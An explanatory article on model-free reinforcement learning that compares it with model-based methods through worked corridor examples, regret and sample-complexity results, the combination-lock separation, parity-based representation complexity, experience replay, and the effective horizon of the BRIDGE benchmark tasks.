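# Model-free reinforcement learning: why it often succeeds and when constraints call for a learned model

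## Reinforcement learning with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Applications of reinforcement learning include games, robotics, autonomous driving, power systems, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

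A model-based method uses a predictor of what the environment will do next, either learned or supplied by its designer, to choose actions or to practise. A model-free method improves its behaviour directly from rewards, without such a predictor. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, calls this division a coarse guide because the distinction blurs in practice. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) noted that model-free methods produced most of the early successes of reinforcement learning with neural networks, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes them as the most widely used class.

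### States, actions and values

A state describes the situation at one moment, completely enough that nothing earlier would help to predict what comes next. For a robot arm, it might include the angle and speed of every joint. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. Researchers call this a Markov decision process. Real agents often see less than the full state. For example, a single video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. In his survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy describes a simple remedy, which is to treat the last few frames together as the state.

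The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Comparing policies requires a single number for each stream of rewards, usually a discounted sum. This sum multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one.

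The value function V(s) is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with an accurate V can tell good states from bad ones, but to pick an action it still has to predict which state each action leads to. With an accurate Q, it can skip that prediction and choose the available action with the highest value.

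For example, an agent might be in a corridor with two squares, A and B. The action *forward* leads from A to B, and from B out of the exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). *Back* leads from B to A, and has no effect in A. All other moves give no reward. If γ = 0.9 and the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards, going forward is worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A. Going back is worth 0.81 from either square, because the agent is then in A and has wasted one step.

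### Learning from rewards alone

The best policy's Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that had the transition probabilities could start from any guess and apply this equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as Chen and colleagues show, so the guesses quickly approach the correct values.

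A model-free agent does not have the probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this by putting one observed transition in place of the average. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes a single number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket together give a new estimate of the action's value, and the third is the old estimate. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If s′ ends the episode, the agent treats the future term as zero.

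Suppose that in the corridor η = 0.5, every Q-value starts at zero, and the agent walks straight to the exit each time. In the first episode, the step from A changes nothing because the values at B are still zero. The step out of the exit then raises Q(B, forward) to 0.5. In the second episode, the new estimate for the step from A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and Q(A, forward) moves halfway from zero to that estimate, reaching 0.225.

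| | Q(A, forward) | Q(B, forward) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After episode 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Correct value | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect spreads backwards through the table one state at a time. In Murphy's three-state version with η = 1, the reward at the exit takes three episodes to reach the first state. The table doesn't record that *forward* leads from A to B. The agent used that fact in an update and did not need to keep it afterwards.

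For problems small enough that the agent can store a separate value for every state and action, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the step size at a suitable rate. A common way to keep exploring is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. The update always uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so the random actions do not spoil the estimates, and Q-learning can also use old data or data that another policy collected.

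Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and the guarantee no longer holds. Because the network's training targets depend on its own current estimates, errors can compound until the estimates diverge. DQN, the 2015 system that beat human players at various Atari video games, limited this problem by computing the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network.

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) divides model-free methods into value-based methods, such as Q-learning, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself. The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE. The agent plays one episode with its current policy, which must choose actions with some randomness. For each action it took, it adds up the discounted rewards that came afterwards. It then adjusts the policy's parameters in proportion to that sum, making the action more likely, or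 less likely if the sum is negative.

Suppose the corridor agent starts with an equal chance of going forward or back in each square and happens to go straight to the exit. If each square has one adjustable parameter, which a logistic function converts to a probability, and the step size is 1, a single REINFORCE update raises the chance of going forward from 0.50 to about 0.61 in both squares. Now suppose the agent instead wastes its first move by going back from A, then walks straight out. The exit reward follows both of its moves at A, so REINFORCE reinforces both. Because REINFORCE also discounts the later update, the two cancel exactly, and the agent learns nothing about A despite reaching the exit.

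The main weakness of policy gradients is that a single episode gives noisy evidence about which action deserved the credit, so learning can be slow. The usual remedy is to learn a value function as well and credit each action only for doing better than expected. Many widely used algorithms are actor-critic methods of this kind. Policy gradients also have strengths, according to Murphy. They provably reach at least a local optimum for many kinds of policy, and they easily handle continuous actions such as a motor's torque, where Q-learning would have to search for the best of infinitely many.

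### Two uses for a dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. People also call it a world model when the agent learns it, often from images. A complete model of the corridor has four entries, one for each combination of square and action. In a first episode, the agent might go back from A, forward to B, back to A, forward to B again and then out. After that episode, Q-learning with η = 0.5 has only one Q-value above zero. An agent that recorded where each move led and what reward it received now has the complete model and can calculate every Q-value exactly without taking another step.

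The saving matters because model-free learning needs a lot of experience. Murphy notes that strong model-free Atari players need millions of frames, or many days of play at normal speed, while people reach the same level in minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice to learn to turn a block to a requested orientation. Some of the gap is provable even in small problems. Chen and colleagues report that plain Q-learning, with at least two actions, can need more samples than the best model-based method by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − γ), so the gap widens as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. Given enough experience, both methods still find the best policy in such problems.

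One use of a model is to generate practice data. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the original scheme, and its simplest version adds two steps to Q-learning:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and performs the ordinary Q-learning update.
2. It stores the observed next state and reward in its model.
3. It picks a state and action from its past at random, looks up the model's prediction of what follows, and applies the same Q-learning update to that imagined transition. It repeats this many times before its next real step.

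After the meandering episode above, a Dyna agent might sample the pair (A, forward). The model predicts B and the update gives Q(A, forward) = 0.225, so the agent gets the benefit of a second walk down the corridor without taking one. As Murphy observes, this simplest form of the method differs little from replaying stored memories. But a model that generalises can also predict the results of actions the agent never took in a given state.

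A learned model can also be wrong. In an example Janner shows, a model's predictions drift over 450 steps from a recognisable wave into a blur, because each prediction starts from the errors of the last. To limit this, he and his coworkers developed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which keeps the predicted runs short and starts each one from a state the agent actually visited. On simulated control tasks, MBPO matched the final performance of the best model-free algorithms, often with a tenth of the data.

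The other use of a model is to plan at the moment of decision. In model predictive control (MPC), the agent considers many short sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards, usually with an estimate of the value of the final state. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then observes the state it has reached and plans again. The candidate sequences may be random, or the agent may refine them over several rounds by sampling new ones close to the best so far.

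Frequent replanning corrects many small errors but not all. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going down first guarantees 20. Going up first leads to one of two equally likely states. In one, moving up next earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other these rewards are swapped. A planner that fixes both moves in advance values any plan beginning with up at 15, so it goes down and gets 20. A planner that takes into account that it will see the state before its second move goes up and is sure of 30. Replanning after the first move doesn't help the first planner, because it has already gone down.

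MPC is slow because the agent has to search at every step, whereas a trained policy produces an action immediately. But the model isn't tied to a particular goal, so it can be used with a new reward or a constraint added later without retraining. Murphy singles out changing constraints as a case where this is useful.

### What "model-free" describes

"Model-free" describes the learning algorithm, not the whole project. OpenAI's robot hand practised in a simulator, a program that engineers wrote to imitate the physics of the hand and block. The simulator was a very detailed model, but the learning algorithm used it only for practice. It learned to estimate future reward, not to predict the next state. Chen and colleagues analyse Q-learning in the same setting, with a simulator that returns a sample next state for any chosen state and action, and they still class the algorithm as model-free.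 A successful model-free method may therefore still have depended on someone knowing how the environment works.

Theorists have proposed more precise definitions of "model-free" than the everyday one, but they use different criteria. Chen and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it uses much less memory than a full model would require. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, instead base the distinction on what information the algorithm may access.

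So far the agent has had only a reward to maximise. A reward allows trade-offs, so a large enough gain can make up for a loss elsewhere. A constraint adds a limit, on collisions, temperature or spending for example, that the agent must not exceed however much reward it would gain. Some limits are easy to respect by trial and error because the agent gets feedback as soon as it exceeds them. Others are harder. When a car approaches a wall too fast on ice, the crash becomes unavoidable before the car has hit anything. Which constraints can an agent meet without learning to predict next states?

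## What model-free methods keep from experience and what they discard

A Q-learning update uses only one number from the next state s′, the highest Q-value there. Suppose a cleaning robot could end up beside its charger with an almost empty battery, or across the room with a full one. If the highest Q-value is currently 0.7 in both states, they have the same effect on the update. The Q-values don't record which actions drain the battery, so if the owner later sets a minimum charge, the robot can't use them to work out which actions to avoid. REINFORCE credits an action using only the later rewards, without using s′.

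### What skipping the model saves

A dynamics model has to predict the whole next state, including parts that never affect the reward, while a value function can ignore those parts. For a robot with a camera, they might include shadows, passers-by and a television. Sun and colleagues point out that models typically have more parameters to fit, and that fitting them can waste effort on unimportant parts of the environment. Recht, in *A Model, You Know What I Mean?*, reports a common argument that finding a policy for one task is often easier than fitting a general-purpose model. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* names flexibility as the main advantage of model-free methods, because designers often have more freedom in specifying a value function or policy than in specifying a model.

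Skipping the model also avoids long chains of predictions. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely right only about 61% of the time. Q-learning never builds such a chain, because every update uses a real reward and a real next state. Its value estimates have errors of their own. But a model that cannot represent how the environment really behaves will stay wrong however much data the agent collects, and so will the plans based on it. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, describe the rule of thumb that practitioners draw from this: model-free methods need more samples but generally end up performing better. (Model errors can do more damage when the agent must also respect a limit, which a later section covers.)

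### In small problems the loss is slight

The discarded information matters least when the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. Theorists often measure the loss as regret, the total reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. Suppose a problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. After T steps in total, any algorithm has a regret of at least order √(H²SAT) on some problem of this size, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

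A model-based algorithm from 2017, UCB-VI, matches this lower bound when T is large. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then plans with them, adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* proved a regret of order √(H³SAT) for a model-free counterpart, optimistic Q-learning. This algorithm differs from ordinary Q-learning in how it explores and how it averages:

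- Every Q-value starts at H, the most reward an episode could give, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.
- Each update adds a bonus to the target. After t visits to the same state and action, the bonus is proportional to 1/√t.
- The step size at visit t is (H + 1)/(H + t), which is much larger than the 1/t of a plain average.

High starting values and exploration bonuses make the agent keep trying an action until it has evidence that the action is poor. Occasional random actions don't ensure this and can need exponentially many episodes in the worst case, though they often work in practice.

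Early targets in optimistic Q-learning are unreliable because they rest on early estimates of the next state's value. A model-based method has counted how often each next state followed, so it can recompute the whole average whenever its value estimates improve. Optimistic Q-learning has no such counts and can only give old targets less weight, which requires a larger step size than a plain average uses. With H = 10, its step size at the hundredth visit is 0.1, against 0.01 for a plain average. After many visits, the most recent tenth of them carries about two-thirds of the weight. Because the older samples contribute little, the estimate is noisier than it would be if all samples counted equally.

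The two regret bounds differ by a factor of √H. Going by these bounds, optimistic Q-learning needs about H times as many steps as UCB-VI to reach the same average regret per step, regardless of the number of states and actions. But it stores only about SAH numbers, while a full model takes about S²AH. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, that is a million numbers instead of a billion.

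*Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) later removed the extra √H for large T by splitting the value estimate into a reference, which stops changing early on, and a small correction. Old targets for a fixed reference don't go out of date, so the algorithm can average them over many more visits. Only the correction needs the fading average. The algorithm decides when to fix the reference by comparing two versions of Q-learning, one that overestimates values and one that underestimates them. Its regret has order √(H²SAT), the same as the lower bound, and it still stores only about SAH numbers.

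That guarantee holds once T exceeds roughly SAH¹⁰. An earlier algorithm with the same regret and memory needed S⁶A⁴H²⁸. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new threshold is 10¹⁴ steps and the old one 10⁵⁰. The proofs require this many steps, but the algorithms may well work with fewer. Li and colleagues also mention a variant of Q-learning with a lower threshold, SAH⁶, but it uses as much memory as a model, so by the memory definition it isn't model-free.

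Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms now achieve the best possible sample efficiency even when data are very scarce, whether the agent has a simulator, explores for itself or learns from a fixed dataset. It is still unknown whether a model-free method can do the same while using less memory than model-based methods.

### In linear control the gap grows with dimension

Tables don't work for continuous quantities such as position and speed. The standard test problem there is linear-quadratic control. The state x is a list of n numbers, the input u is a list of d numbers such as motor forces, and the next state is

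x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

The agent pays a cost that is a quadratic function of x and u, and it doesn't know the matrices A and B.

Tu and Recht first compared two ways of evaluating a fixed policy u = Kx. The value function of such a policy is a quadratic form, xᵀPx up to a constant factor, so the task is to estimate the n × n matrix P. The model-based method uses least squares on data from one long run to fit the matrix that maps each state to the next, then computes P from that matrix with a standard equation. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), fits P directly by requiring that the estimated values of successive states differ by the observed cost.

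LSTD has a larger error than the fitted model on every problem of this kind once the run is long enough. On one family of problems with n state variables, the squared error after T steps is at most of order n²/T with the fitted model, while with LSTD it is at least of order n³/T. With 20 state variables, LSTD would therefore need something like 20 times as much data to reach the same error. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on n²/T for these problems by more than a constant factor.

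By a rough count, the factor of n seems to come from the number of equations each transition provides. Both methods estimate on the order of n² numbers, but a transition gives the model-based method n equations, one for each coordinate of the next state, and gives LSTD only one, about cost.

On the task of finding a good policy, Tu and Recht compared a fitted model with REINFORCE. REINFORCE can reduce its noise by measuring rewards against an expected amount, called a baseline, and they tried three versions. The table gives the order of the excess cost after N episodes of T steps each. Its last column gives the ratios for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100, ignoring constants.

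| Method | Excess cost | Compared with the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE with the exact advantage of each action | d²n/N | 5 |
| REINFORCE with the exact value function as baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| REINFORCE with effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |

The advantage is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. A real agent would have to estimate the advantage or the value function from data, but here REINFORCE was given the exact values, so the comparison favours it. However, the result is narrow. The problems do not penalize inputs, and the inputs can completely cancel the predictable part of the next state. Tu and Recht chose such problems because policy gradients are then sure to converge to the best policy. The figures also cover only one algorithm with one schedule of step sizes, in the limit of many episodes. A cleverer model-free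 method might do better.

Recht gives a small example of the same gap, using a simplified quadrotor with two state variables and one input. A single run of ten steps with random inputs was enough to estimate the dynamics to three digits, and the controller computed from that estimate was nearly optimal. The model-free methods had to choose only two numbers, the gains of a linear controller. In the best of ten attempts, they performed comparably after about 500 runs. The median policy-gradient attempt took about 4,000 runs, and the worst was still unstable after 5,000. Picking controllers uniformly at random worked better than policy gradients. Recht says his policy-gradient code may contain a bug and that he has no simple way to tell.

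In all these examples, both the system and the fitted model were linear, so the model-based method had the right kind of model from the start. This matters even more in the next result.

### When different states look the same

Comparing particular algorithms can't show that every model-free method is at a disadvantage. For that, one needs a definition that covers them all. The one based on memory is no help outside small tables: in linear-quadratic control, for instance, a model takes no more room than a Q-function. The information-based definition from Sun and colleagues does work there. Suppose a learner starts with a set G of candidate functions, such as possible Q-functions or policies. For each state x, one can list the output of every candidate for every action:

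Φ(x) = [ g(x, a) for every g in G and every action a ]

On this definition, an algorithm is model-free if it uses only the list Φ(x) as information about x. Q-learning meets this definition. Policy gradient methods do too, because a learner can work out the gradients from how the outputs change between neighbouring candidates.

In a small tabular problem, the definition excludes nothing, because G contains every possible function. For each state, one of these functions equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so the list identifies the agent's state exactly. If G is more limited, two different states can produce the same list, and a model-free learner can't tell them apart.

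Sun and colleagues showed how harmful this can be by constructing a problem like a combination lock. In each episode, the agent makes a series of choices between left and right, and the state records them. Only one sequence, unknown to the agent, is correct. At the last step, the environment replaces every wrong choice in the record with a cross. The reward is 1 if there are no crosses and 0 otherwise.

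Suppose the secret is right, right, left, right, and the agent tries right, left, left, left. The final record reads right, cross, left, cross. An agent that knows a cross marks a wrong choice only has to change its second and fourth choices to right, and it opens the lock on its next attempt.

A model-free learner gets much less from the same attempt. The candidates in G are the optimal Q-functions for all the possible secrets. They all give the final state a value of 0 if there is any cross and 1 if there is none, so the list Φ(x) is all zeros after every failed attempt, wherever the crosses are. The lists for earlier states reveal only which choices the agent has made, which it already knew. The agent can do no better than try sequences one at a time, and with 30 choices there are more than a billion.

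The proof compares this lock with another in which a single mistake puts a cross in every position. No algorithm can do better than guessing on the second lock, and a model-free learner gets identical lists from both. The theorem covers a family of at most 2^H problems with horizon H. The number of episodes a model-based algorithm needs grows only polynomially with H. Any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2^H episodes has, on some problem in the family, at least a one-in-three chance of ending with a policy that falls more than half the maximum reward short of the best.

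The theorem depends on what each algorithm is given at the start. The model-based algorithm gets a set of models that contains the true one. The model-free algorithm gets a set of Q-functions that contains the true one, which is a weaker assumption because the true model determines the true Q-function but not the reverse. In practice, the agent isn't given a list of possible locks.

The lower bound also depends on the choice of G. Sun and colleagues show that it no longer holds for a somewhat larger set, which adds the optimal Q-functions for some extra, made-up rewards, such as a reward for having no cross in the third position. The outputs then reveal every position, and the number of episodes a model-free learner needs no longer grows with the length of the lock.

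A large neural network can also represent a much richer set of functions than the one in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that DQN would fail on the lock. But being able to represent the crosses helps little if the update doesn't use them. After a failed attempt, the target for the last move is zero wherever the crosses are.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation Between RL Methods*, tested practical algorithms on a related problem. Chance sends the agent down one of two branches. On the first, it has no control but sometimes reaches a rewarding final state by luck. On the second, its choices determine the final state, and only one of exponentially many possible final states is that same rewarding one. The experiment included two model-free methods with neural networks: fitted Q-iteration, a relative of DQN, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular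 actor-critic method. Both soon failed as the horizon grew, despite 50,000 practice episodes.

A different method handled much longer horizons with only 1,000 episodes. It acted at random, took the best-rewarded final state it had seen as its goal, and learned to predict which action it had taken in each state, given where the episode ended. With the goal as the specified endpoint, the predictor produced the right actions. The method never learns to predict the next state, so it is model-free in the everyday sense. It also doesn't need a list of possible environments, which answers one objection to the lock result. The accompanying theorem also applies to some model-based methods, including tree search that evaluates the states it reaches only by learned scores of a certain kind. Success on this problem depends on whether the learner uses the information in the states it reaches. Learning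 a dynamics model is one way to use that information, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will.

### Simple dynamics can have complicated values

The right function may be hard to write down, regardless of how much data a learner needs to find it. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example with very simple rules. The state is a row of n bits. Each action flips two of them, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever all the bits are 0.

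A model of this environment needs only the flipping rule and a check for all zeros. The optimal Q-function must compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, to tell whether a state has any value. This is because flipping two bits never changes the parity. The agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one move, but it can never get there from 0111.

The complexity measure here is the size of a circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates. With a fixed number of layers, the model needs a circuit whose size grows polynomially with n, while a classic theorem shows that the circuit needed to compute parity grows exponentially. The fixed number of layers is essential to this result, because a deeper circuit can compute parity with few gates by processing the bits one at a time.

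The example is also a problem only for methods that learn values. A good policy is simply to flip two of the remaining 1s. If the number of 1s is odd, no action is better than any other, so a policy-gradient method could in principle represent this policy without computing parity.

Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of environments called majority MDPs, and show that in nearly all of them the model is simple but the optimal Q-function is exponentially complex. They also describe an earlier example, from 2020, with one continuous state variable and two actions, where the dynamics consist of a few straight-line pieces but the optimal Q-function needs exponentially many.

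Zhu and colleagues found evidence in less artificial problems too. They trained neural networks to approximate the dynamics, the reward and the optimal Q-function in several robot tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The errors were consistently lower for the dynamics and the reward than for the Q-function. Models are not always simpler, though. For the robot with a television in its camera's view, the value function can ignore the television, but a full model cannot.

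### Replay, and what a learned model adds

Many model-free agents keep their observations. DQN stores its transitions and repeatedly draws old ones for further updates, a technique called experience replay. In the corridor from the previous section, an agent that has walked once from A to B and out could replay those two transitions until Q(A, forward) reached 0.9 and Q(B, forward) reached 1.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) treats stored transitions as a simple kind of model that makes no errors about the events it contains. A learned model can improve on this one only by generalising to unseen transitions. But a neural network that estimates values also generalises, so it isn't obvious why generalising through a model should work better.

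Part of the explanation is a theorem that Young and colleagues proved about deterministic environments with known rewards. It compares two ways of using observed transitions to narrow down a set of candidate Q-functions, each of which is optimal for some possible model. The first rules out every Q-function that violates Bellman's equation on those transitions, which is roughly what Q-learning does when it replays a fixed dataset until its Q-values stop changing. The second rules out every model that contradicts the transitions and keeps the optimal Q-functions of the remaining models. The second method never leaves more Q-functions than the first, and sometimes leaves fewer.

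The combination lock shows how large the difference can be. With 30 choices, by Bellman's equation, a failed attempt rules out only the Q-function for the sequence the agent just tried, leaving more than a billion others. The same attempt rules out every model but the true one. Replaying it wouldn't rule out more Q-functions, because each replay gives the same zero.

If the set of models contains every possible transition table, both approaches leave the same Q-functions possible. A model that doesn't generalise therefore has no advantage over replay, which is consistent with the small gap in tabular problems. The theorem also assumes that both approaches start from the same knowledge and that the set contains the true model. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with neural networks, so Young and colleagues tested the idea in mazes.

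Each maze was a 3 × 3 grid with the goal in the top left corner and a penalty of 1 per step. The training data included every possible move in mazes with one wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the amount of training data from them varied. One agent was a DQN trained directly on the stored moves. Two others first trained an ordinary neural network to predict the next observation, then trained a DQN on predicted sequences of one step or ten steps, starting from stored states. Each agent was trained in 30 separate runs, and it failed if a test maze had any cell where the networks from most runs rated a wrong move highest.

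| Data from the two-wall mazes | Stored moves only | Model, one-step runs | Model, ten-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows the benefit most clearly. In the bottom middle cell of one test maze, the correct move is to go right, because a wall blocks the way up. In every one-wall maze, going up from that cell had been better. The path data from the new maze included no attempt to go up, so the DQN without a model still rated going up above going right. The learned model could predict the result of the missing move. Whether a step succeeds depends only on where the agent is and whether the neighbouring cell has a wall, and the network had learned this from the one-wall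 mazes without any built-in knowledge of grids. The value of a step depends on the whole layout, so it transfers less well to a new maze.

When the data come only from the farthest cell, one-step predictions add nothing, because the dataset already contains every move from that cell. Ten-step predictions can leave the cell and find the rest of the path. With no data from the test mazes, even ten-step predictions fail, because they start from stored states and never enter a new maze. Young and colleagues note that planning when the agent chooses an action would help, because it could start its predictions from its current maze.

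## Why random exploration is often enough

Optimistic Q-learning uses bonuses to encourage the agent to try actions it has rarely taken. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), most working systems instead take an occasional random action or add noise to the chosen one, which works poorly on long tasks.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a chain of states in which the best policy moves right at every step. All the Q-values start at zero, so the agent breaks ties at random until it first finds a reward, and the number of episodes this takes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the reward requires 30 right moves in a row and any left move sends the agent back to the start, a random agent succeeds in about one in a billion 30-move episodes.

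Systematic exploration works much better here. The algorithm R-MAX assumes that every untried action pays the maximum reward, so its plans keep leading it to actions it hasn't tried. In a deterministic task, where chance plays no part, it needs at most SAT steps, or 1,800 for this chain. (In this section, T is the length of one episode, not of the whole training run.)

If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, systematic exploration doesn't help either. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers a task in which exactly one of the Aᵀ possible sequences earns a reward, like the previous section's combination lock without its crosses. The paper proves that any learning algorithm must try about half the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one.

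Yet DQN and PPO explore randomly and learn many games quickly. Those games must be easier than the worst case in some way that the usual theory doesn't capture.

### What random play reveals

To look for the difference, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of what every action does in every state. For many popular benchmarks, nobody even knew how many states there were. The researchers wrote a program that tries every action in the first state, then does the same in each new state it reaches. Their collection, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (video games with computer-generated levels), and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds). The largest tasks have tens of millions of states. The researchers used the tables only for analysis, and PPO and DQN did not use them.

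With the tables, Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the exact Q-function of the random policy. For each action, this function gives the average total reward the agent would get by taking that action and then acting at random until the end. The random policy itself usually plays terribly, but in 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent that always picks the action with the highest value plays optimally.

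| | PPO finds the best policy within 5 million steps | PPO does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy play on the random policy's Q-function is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |

PPO solves 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second.

Random play can be informative because a useful action often makes later random actions more likely to earn a reward. In a grid world, a step towards the exit raises the chance that a random walk will reach it. Greedy play chooses the action with the highest value under random play. If a deterministic task gives a reward only for reaching a goal, greedy play is always optimal, because an action has a positive value under random play exactly when the agent can still reach the goal. All 33 MiniGrid tasks are of this kind, so greedy play is guaranteed to be optimal in them. It is also optimal in 71 of the other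 122 tasks.

The lock is also a task with a single goal. Its correct first action has a higher value under random play than the wrong ones, but the difference is so small that the agent needs an exponential number of episodes to detect it. A task's difficulty therefore also depends on how many random episodes it takes to tell the actions apart.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), around this idea. It has two settings, a lookahead depth k and a number of rollouts m. A rollout is an episode that the agent finishes with random actions.

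1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the first state. There are Aᵏ of them.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with it and continue at random to the end, and average their total rewards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action permanently.
4. Start all later episodes with the actions fixed so far, and repeat the procedure for the next step until all T actions are fixed.

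GORP can return to a state without learning to predict next states, because replaying the same actions in a deterministic task always leads to the same state.

GORP makes T decisions. Each one requires m episodes of T steps for each of Aᵏ sequences, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps. Writing m as a power of A combines depth and rollouts into one exponent:

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The total number of steps is then T²Aᴴ.

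Suppose a task has 4 actions, 50 steps and an effective horizon of 3. This could mean that GORP needs to look one step ahead with 16 rollouts per action, because 1 + log₄ 16 = 3. Each of its 50 decisions then takes 4 × 16 = 64 episodes, for a total of 3,200 episodes or 160,000 steps, which matches the formula 50² × 4³. In the worst case, trying half of all action sequences would take 50 × 4⁵⁰/2 steps, or about 3 × 10³¹. GORP's total doesn't depend on the number of states. The bound for R-MAX is 200 steps per state, so it is higher than GORP's if a task with these same values has more than 800 states.

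Real tasks show a similar gap. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road using three actions, the effective horizon is at most 8.1. This gives a bound of about 18 million steps, compared with a worst-case figure of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The number of rollouts a decision needs depends on how clearly the averages differ. When rewards are never negative and k is large enough for greedy play to be optimal, on the order of QV*/Δ² rollouts are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here Q is the highest action value after k steps of lookahead and random play, V* is the most reward the agent could still collect, and Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best.

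On the lock, with k = 1, Q and Δ both equal 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ and V* equals 1. The formula gives Aᵀ⁻¹ rollouts, so the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If each correct action instead gives a reward of 1 until the first mistake, then Q is at most 2, Δ is at least 1 and V* is at most T, so the number of rollouts is only of order T. Giving the same rewards all at once at the end doesn't change this number, because every rollout runs to the end and collects the same total. Delayed reward alone therefore doesn't make random exploration fail.

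PPO and DQN work differently from GORP, and their exploration changes as they learn. Laidlaw and colleagues proved similar bounds for two variants of GORP, one closer to policy-gradient methods and one closer to DQN, but their main evidence is experimental. They counted the steps PPO and DQN needed to find an optimal policy in each task and compared the counts with several predictions. In the table, the correlation measures how well a prediction ranks the tasks that the algorithm solved, and the error is the factor by which a typical prediction is wrong.

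| Prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Error, PPO | Error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| SAT, the bound for R-MAX | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Lookahead that ignores all later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty for PPO or DQN about as well as the other algorithm's results do. The SAT bound is closer in absolute size but ranks the tasks poorly. A cutoff on the effective-horizon bound also predicts whether an algorithm will succeed at all, with 86% accuracy for both. This is a clear improvement for PPO, where the next best theoretical bound reaches 75%, but not for DQN, where two other bounds reach 85%.

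### Making random play more informative

Designers often help an agent explore by adding small rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. In the standard form, they assign each state a potential Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. An agent that walks in a circle gains no extra reward, because the additions cancel.

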